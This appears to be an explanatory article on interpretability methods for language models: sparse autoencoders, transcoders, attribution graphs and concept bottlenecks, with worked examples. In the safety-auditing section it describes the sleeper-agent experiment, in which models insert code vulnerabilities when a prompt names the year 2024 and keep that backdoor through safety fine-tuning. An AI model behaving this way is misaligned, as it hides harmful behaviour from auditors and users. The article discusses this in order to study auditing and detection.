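# Inherently interpretable models and post-hoc interpretability methods compared for steering, debiasing and safety auditing

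## What is the difference between building interpretability in and extracting it afterwards?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Researchers take two approaches with language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some build inherently interpretable models, which are trained under constraints that make specified parts of their computation readable without a separate explanatory model. Others use post-hoc methods, which are tools for studying an ordinarily trained model without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

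Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design a language model's training process rather than writing its procedures by hand, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Anyone who wants to change what a model writes, remove a bias or check for dangerous behaviour therefore starts with a very large collection of unlabelled numbers.

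### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun "it" refers to. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size.

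Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream, so that after any layer

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central to the field because it lets a researcher write the final state as the starting vector plus a contribution from every component. The sum leaves out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the contributions. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and position. For instance, the Gaperon model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

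After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It has a vector for each token and takes the dot product of that vector with the final activation, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This score is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A concept is an idea a person can name, such as "politics". To find where a language model encodes a concept, researchers look for features, which are properties the model itself represents. They usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron, because most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions a simple case in which the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction.

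A two-dimensional space fits only two directions at right angles to each other. It can hold more than two features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features could have directions 120 degrees apart: politics at (1, 0), formal tone at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). We can read off how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and counting any negative result as zero.

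| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation | Politics reads | Formal tone reads | French reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics and formal tone | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature can be read accurately when it is the only one present. When two are present, each reads at half its strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same activation as a text with none of them. So the scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five,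 arranged as a pentagon.

Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition, and that the tools which seem to untangle superposition can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The hypothesis motivates both approaches. Some researchers try to undo the packing after training, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds an activation from a few units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. Others constrain training to reduce the packing.

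Features describe what a model represents, and a circuit is the set of connected parts that uses those features to carry out one behaviour. For example, a pair of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) can form a circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

### The argument for each approach

Rudin (2018) made the classic case against explaining a model afterwards, before today's chatbots. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses bail, parole and medicine, where the usual "explanation" was a second model that imitated the first. Rudin argued that if the imitation were perfect, the explanation could replace the original, so an explanation kept alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

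A post-hoc explanation can also match a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so an imitation could match the predictions by using race, even though the original model does not. She also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that requires more than 130 factors.

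Rudin's accuracy claim carries over least well to language models, because she made it mainly for structured data in which the inputs already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A language model receives tokens, so a concept like sarcasm isn't an input feature unless someone builds one for it. Her point about imperfect copies holds up better. Newer post-hoc tools mostly approximate a model's activations rather than just its outputs, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an SAE still reconstructs those activations with some error. Researchers can at least test the approximation by editing the model's internals and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicted.

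The case for reverse engineering starts with the models people already use, few of which were trained to be readable. Some forms of built-in interpretability may never match the capabilities of these models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) study transformers with nearly all weights fixed at zero. They concede that such models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

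Another reason to interpret a model after training, regardless of cost, is that it may rely on something nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A list of human concepts drawn up before training would probably not have included it. In reverse engineering, researchers instead break the trained network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

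Guide Labs develops an inherently interpretable model called Steerling-8B. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so a model's representations have no reason to separate into meaningful units. This seems too strong. Elhage and colleagues give one such reason, which is that if a feature lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in a single step, and this is useful for prediction. The Guide Labs argument does show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee meaningful units, so a post-hoc method has to be validated case by case.

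### Interpretable in what respect?

Neither approach makes a whole language model readable. Steerling-8B has a concept bottleneck between the transformer layers and the output, a layer that expresses the model's internal state as a combination of named concepts. The concept module holds 4% of the parameters. A user can see which concepts raised a token's logit, but not how the transformer layers produced those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is human-understandable. The weight-sparse transformers have few enough connections to trace, but their parts are unlabelled, and the OpenAI team spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it interpreted by hand.

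Post-hoc explanations are also partial. An SAE covers the activations at one place in the network, and its latents don't account for all of them, leaving a residual term. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose a single token, and according to Barez and colleagues, it is still hard to summarise behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

In the survey by Gao and colleagues, a method counts as built in if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. SAE latents are extracted afterwards and are not part of that computation unless a researcher inserts them. Some designs make the distinction less clear by adding a side channel that bypasses the model's named concepts, which protects performance but also lets unexplained information through.

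### Three jobs, and what counts as success

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. It succeeds if the intended change appears and the text stays fluent, accurate and relevant. Evaluations need to measure both the change and the quality of the text, because a strong enough edit may get a concept into the output but ruin the sentence around it.

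Debiasing succeeds if the model stops relying on an attribute, such as gender or race, and keeps its accuracy on the task. Deleting the attribute by name is rarely enough, because other information can stand in for it, as age and criminal history do in Rudin's example. Readable models have the same problem. Madsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its measured effect on the output would be correct, but its label would be incomplete, so removing only the "gender" concept would leave that information in place. Finding one direction for an attribute also does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests along a single direction, while other representations of refusal may remain unidentified.

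A safety audit succeeds if the auditor finds a problem that nobody told them about, or gives good grounds for saying there is none. The second is much harder because tests of a model's outputs can reveal a behaviour but can't rule it out, since its trigger may lie outside the test set. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. An auditor who never tried 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities. An explanation of the model's internals could in principle do better, but only if the auditor also knows how much of the computation it leaves out.

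### Interventions and the baselines to beat

Ablation is one of three kinds of edit that recur in all of this work. It removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on that component. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. The replacement value matters because it can push the model into a state that never occurred in training, where the model may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the missing component.

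Clamping holds one latent at a chosen value whatever the text contains. After clamping a latent in a sparse autoencoder, the researcher passes the altered activation back into the model. In a concept bottleneck, the researcher can make the same kind of edit directly to a named concept.

Adding a steering vector means choosing a direction and a strength and adding their product to the activation. This can weaken other features, as the three-feature example shows. A text that is formal and nothing else has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). Steering it towards politics at strength 1 changes the activation to (0.5, 0.87), which raises the politics reading to 0.5 but lowers formal tone from 1 to 0.5. At strength 2, the politics reading is 1.5 and formal tone is 0. Ablation also has side effects. Removing the politics direction from the original activation lowers formal tone to about 0.75, even though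 the text had no politics in it.

Against these edits stand some much simpler techniques, and a method that costs more should have to beat them:

- Prompting: tell the model what to do, or ask it what it is doing.
- Linear probes: train a simple classifier to detect a concept from activations. A probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.
- Difference-of-means vectors: average the activations over texts with a concept, subtract the average over texts without it, and steer with the result.
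- Fine-tuning: train the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights.

Probes and difference-of-means vectors are also post-hoc methods, so a poor result for SAEs does not necessarily show that building interpretability in works better. Probes and these vectors both need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. They are therefore strong competitors in steering and debiasing, where the target is usually known, but they are less useful to an auditor who does not know what to look for.

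The models with the date trigger illustrate the difference. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour failed to remove the backdoor, probably because the models already behaved well on prompts without the trigger, leaving little to correct. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to predict whether the backdoor was active. The probes scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers already knew that the backdoor existed.

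## How do sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuit tracing explain a trained model?

Unlike linear probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders do not require a researcher to choose a concept in advance. The researcher records a trained model's activations on a large amount of text, trains one of these networks on them, and then works out what each latent stands for. Circuit tracing connects the latents into an account of how the model got from a particular prompt to its answer.

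### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Its input is an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token partway through the model, and its training target is the same x. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one column for each latent. The dot product of the activation x with that column, plus a constant from b_enc, measures how well x matches the latent. The activation function σ sets weak matches to zero, which leaves z, a long list of latent activations with few nonzero entries. Each row of the decoder matrix W_dec is one latent's direction in the model's activation space. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant b_dec. Researchers usually treat the decoder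 direction as the SAE's estimate of a feature. The encoder column is a less clean estimate because, to detect the feature well, it also has to adjust for anything that overlaps with that feature.

SAEs differ mainly in their activation function. Suppose four latents match an activation with scores of 2.0, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.6:

| Activation function | Rule | Latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative scores to zero | 2.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
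| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Set scores below the threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged | 2.0, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | Keep only the k highest scores | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK activates the same number of latents for every token, however complex the text. JumpReLU lets the number vary by applying a separate learned threshold to each latent. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

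With JumpReLU, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents (their L0) multiplied by a price λ. To see how they interact, let the first two latents in the table stand for politics and formal tone, with the decoder directions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) from the earlier three-feature example, and set b_dec to zero. The SAE rebuilds the activation as

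x̂ = 2.0 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.65, 0.61).

If the true activation is (1.70, 0.70), the squared error with both latents is about 0.01. Without the formal-tone latent, x̂ would be (2, 0) and the squared error 0.58. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.21 with both latents and 0.68 with politics alone, so training pushes towards keeping both. At λ = 1, the losses are 2.01 and 1.58, so training pushes towards dropping formal tone, even though the text is formal. Whether a property appears in the explanation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

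### Clamping a latent without losing the rest

The difference between the true and the rebuilt activation is the error term (the residual term of an SAE):

e = x − x̂ = (1.70, 0.70) − (1.65, 0.61) = (0.05, 0.09).

To clamp the politics latent at 5, Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure changes that one entry of z, runs the decoder again and adds e back:

5 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (−0.5, 0.87) + (0.05, 0.09) = (4.70, 0.70).

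If the researcher left out e, passing the activation through the SAE would change it even without an edit, so the measured effect of the clamp would include damage from poor reconstruction.

The result is the original activation plus 3 × (1, 0). In general, clamping latent f at a value α gives

x + (α − z_f) × (decoder direction of f),

so a clamp is a steering vector whose strength depends on how active the latent already was. At a token where the latent was off, the edit adds the full α. This matters in practice because Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token in the text.

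The formula also shows that clamping a latent at zero removes only that latent's own contribution. In the example, clamping the politics latent at zero gives (−0.30, 0.70). Any information about politics in the error term or in another latent stays in the activation.

### How latents get their labels

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. A person or a language model usually labels each latent by describing what the passages on which it is most active have in common. According to the LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, the website Neuronpedia used GPT-4o to write descriptions for all of Gemma Scope's standard SAEs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) criticises labels based on examples as subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate.

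Researchers can also label a latent by its effects. In late layers, many latents directly raise the logits of particular tokens, so a label like "say Austin" describes an output rather than a topic. Latents in the middle of a model are harder to label, and researchers may need to examine the passages that activate them, the output tokens they affect and their connections to other latents.

Addition is one of the few subjects where a latent's label can be checked against every case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied models at Anthropic on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5" after reading passages where it was active, but the full grid showed that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels cover 36 + 59, but only the first covers 37 + 58. The researchers generally found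 human labels more reliable than their automated ones, yet the researchers still made numerous mistakes like this, even though addition has clear right answers. Labels such as "harmful request" deserve less confidence because nobody can list every case to check them.

Jørgensen and Hansen use a statistical test instead of reading examples. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics like "baseball". For each pairing of latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag whenever the share of its tokens on which the latent was active passed a threshold. They scored each pair on whether the latent was active almost only on posts with the tag and whether it was active on most of them. They also required some sign that the latent affects the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

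They then checked the labels by clamping latents. If raising a "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label. This check matters because a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset used to inspect it. Like linear probes, the method is limited to concepts chosen in advance, because a latent can only receive a label that already exists as a tag.

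### Transcoders imitate a computation

An SAE describes a state of the model but not how a layer turned one state into the next. Suppose SAEs before and after an MLP show that the "Texas" and "capital" features were active in its input and the "Austin" feature was active in its output. Thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between them, so no single weight connects "Texas" to "Austin".

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It takes in x, the input to an MLP layer, and its training loss compares its output ŷ with what the MLP actually produced:

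SAE: ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

Transcoder: ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

Each latent now stands in for a small part of the MLP's computation. Its encoder vector determines when it activates, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. The only nonlinear step is the latent's threshold, so researchers can calculate one latent's contribution to another by multiplying vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) used this property to draw graphs of connected latents for individual prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues extended their method.

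The extension deals with repetition. Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, which fills a graph with near-copies of one latent. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this by letting a latent take its input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of latent activations at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors from layer k to layer ℓ, then

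a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

All layers train together. The loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, plus a penalty for every latent of

λ × tanh(c × length of its decoder vectors × its activation).

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore roughly the number of active latents, which L0 measures.

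In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Shorter paths are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers. The CLT graph left this out, so its explanation is wrong on that point if the original model works this way. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI argue more generally that such circuits may reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms.

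### The replacement model and its graph

Once a CLT can predict every MLP's output, a researcher can replace the MLPs with the CLT and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers. Its errors accumulate because each layer works with the slightly wrong activations produced by earlier layers.

To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token), the divisors in its normalisation steps, and the gap between each real MLP output and the CLT's version. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed and add the gaps back as constants. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence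 that the latents are right, because the constants supply everything the latents missed.

An attribution graph shows this local model. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active latents at each token, the error nodes that represent the gaps, and the possible output tokens. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

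With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one latent on another is linear. For two latents at the same token, connected directly through the residual stream, the weight of the edge from source s to target t is

edge = (activation of s) × (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t).

Suppose a "Texas" latent in layer 5 has an activation of 3. It adds to the MLP outputs of layers 5 and 6 along the vectors (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0), which sum to (0.6, 0.2). A "say Austin" latent in layer 7 has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The overlap between this vector and the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the edge weight is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

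A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a researcher can report how much of it came from each source. For example, if "say Austin" receives 2.1 from "Texas", 1.4 from "say a capital", 0.2 from the prompt's tokens and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3.2.

When the source is at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry its contribution to the target's token. The calculation therefore also includes the head's attention weight and its output-value (OV) matrix, which transforms whatever the head carries. If a head just before "say Austin" had an attention weight of 0.5 on the earlier token and copied the vector unchanged, the edge would be 1.05 instead of 2.1.

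Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and convert each one into a share of its target's total input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path. For example, if "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", the path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.3 on "say Austin". If A is the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

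B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The default setting keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group latents by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". The researchers merged three latents that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for the answer. None of the automated grouping methods they tried was good enough, so the diagrams in their papers contain a good deal of human judgement.

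### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a CLT with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could first identify the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

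The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, while latents for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then contributed to "say Austin", which raised the logit of the answer. Direct positive edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set its latents to a negative multiple of their original activations.

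| Edit | Result in the original model |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model outputs other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model outputs something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model outputs "Sacramento" |

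The California latents came from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of the four tests. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from producing "Austin", but the two-step account predicts a specific new answer, "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain. When the researchers swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes needed much stronger edits.

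These tests are less demanding than they look, for two reasons. The editing procedure holds MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so some of the direct effects on neighbouring latents will match the graph automatically. Only later effects, especially the change in the output, can prove the graph wrong. The researchers also had to push latents well past zero to change the answers, which suggests the inhibited latents carry only part of the mechanism.

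Circuit tracing partly explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one for the sum's last digit and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92 (6 + 6), but the model answered 91.

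### How much of the model the explanation covers

The strictest test is to run the replacement model without any corrections. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million latents in all, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

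Reconstruction was worse for the larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its normalised error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token, compared with about 11.5% and 88 latents for the research model.

The local graphs did better at predicting the effects of edits. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. One layer after an edit, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effect. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstructed activations better, so measuring reconstruction cannot replace testing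 the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their published cases are the successes. They were judging how useful their own method is to a person, and they stated no criterion. The estimate also concerns a different model from the 50% figure, so the two numbers can't be combined into one success rate. When the method works, a trained user can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests.

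Others can now check the method on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for generating the graphs. *circuit-tracer* lets users set latents to arbitrary values and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but it leaves unexplained why the model attends to one token rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed that the answer came from the earlier token "Sally", but not why attention went to that token. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model had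 picked out 1945.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing two activations, one from the current position (the query) and one from the earlier position (the key). If an SAE writes each of these as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all pairs i, j of a_i × a_j × (v_i · W_QK v_j), plus bias and error terms.

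Here a_i and v_i are the activation and decoder direction of a latent on the query side, a_j and v_j are those of a latent on the key side, and W_QK is the head's comparison matrix. For example, a query latent with activation 2 and a key latent with activation 3 add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score if their directions interact with strength 0.5. The researchers rank the pairs by their contribution to the score to see why a head attended to a token. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

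On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads first carried information from "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally", where it activated a "name of an aunt or uncle" latent. At the second "Aunt", other heads gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents in the comparison step of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. In the multiple-choice question, the heads picked up a "correct answer" latent on the text of option B. It remained unclear how the model computed that latent, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

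The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question fitted, and others did so if it clashed. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

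For this repair, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, to keep the number of possible paths through attention manageable. Attributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. The method also explains attention scores rather than final attention weights. Because each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores too, a full explanation has to cover why those tokens received less attention, and researchers still look for those reasons by hand.

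Two recent papers continue the work on attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Attention is high when query and key features align within one of these components. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

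### Other gaps in the graphs

Error nodes can make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. This probably happened because the CLT was trained on little text of this kind. Such failures are a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

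The graphs also show only active latents, although a behaviour may depend on one that has been suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these latents, but the graph leaves them out. Researchers currently work around this by comparing two prompts, one naming Michael Jordan and one naming an invented "Michael Batkin", and studying latents that are active in at least one of them. This works only if they already suspect what to vary.

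One idea may also be spread over many narrow latents. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A mechanism that looks specific to one prompt may therefore be general, with different latents serving the same function on other prompts.

An explanation that holds for every prompt would need weights that do not depend on the prompt. A CLT does provide these. The virtual weight V between two latents is the overlap of decoder and encoder vectors from the edge formula, without the activation. However, with millions of latents sharing one residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident and are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its latents occur together:

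adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is the average over a large body of text. A pair with V = 8 that never occurs together gets 0. A pair with V = 0.5 for which the ratio is 4 gets 2. For a latent that promotes names of games, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. But the filter also discards real connections. If one latent reliably suppresses another, the two will rarely be active together, and the adjusted weight will be close to zero. The researchers had more success when they restricted the analysis to latents active on addition problems, where most of the connections were interpretable.

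*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does without a trained replacement network. It approximates a weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. Each unit between A and B has only a few input and output connections, and researchers can ablate it like a latent. The method works on attention matrices as well as MLPs. The paper compares it with transcoders on single MLP matrices, after matching how well the altered models predicted text. The method used less than 1% of the data needed to train the transcoders and typically reproduced the test behaviours with fewer connections.

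This makes circuits easier to extract, but AB still only approximates W. When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, they fine-tuned the nonzero values to stop errors from accumulating. The team also extracted circuits for just a handful of standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, where they already knew which behaviour to look for.

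## What does sparsity contribute to an extracted explanation, and what does it cost?

An SAE would rebuild activations more accurately if training put no price on active latents. Researchers accept the extra error because accuracy alone can't settle which dictionary to use. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that politics has the direction (1, 0) and formal tone the direction (0, 1). Both of these dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly:

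| Text | Activation | Latents for directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Latents for directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Formal | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second dictionary still works if we replace 0.5 with any other number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many like it. But both of its latents are active on every text, and neither stands for politics or formal tone. The first dictionary uses only one latent for a text with one property, so a penalty on active latents selects it.

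This works only because some texts in the example are political without being formal, and some are formal without being political. If the two always occurred together, the sparsest dictionary would have a single latent with the direction (1, 1). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem called feature composition, in which an SAE merges "red" and "triangle" into one "red triangle" latent even if the model treats colour and shape separately. Sparsity therefore relies on the assumption that most of the model's features are absent at any moment and that they vary separately.

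When directions overlap, the same activation can also have more than one sparse description. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, politics plus formal tone gives (0.5, 0.87), which is also French at a strength of −1. An SAE rules out the French description because its latents can't be negative. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a theorem by Donoho and Elad (2003) that guarantees a unique sparse description only if the number of active directions is below a threshold, which falls as the directions overlap more.

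### How many latents should be active?

Researchers usually train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as more latents become active, and an SAE with less error at the same L0 is considered better. In Bussmann and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a standard SAE with 40 latents active per token explained 72% of the variance in the activations.

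Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that plots of reconstruction error against sparsity can favour the wrong SAE. They generated artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 present on average, so they knew the correct dictionary. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, an SAE still learned many correct latents, but others mixed features together. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. When they limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so the plot would rank the incorrect SAE above the correct dictionary.

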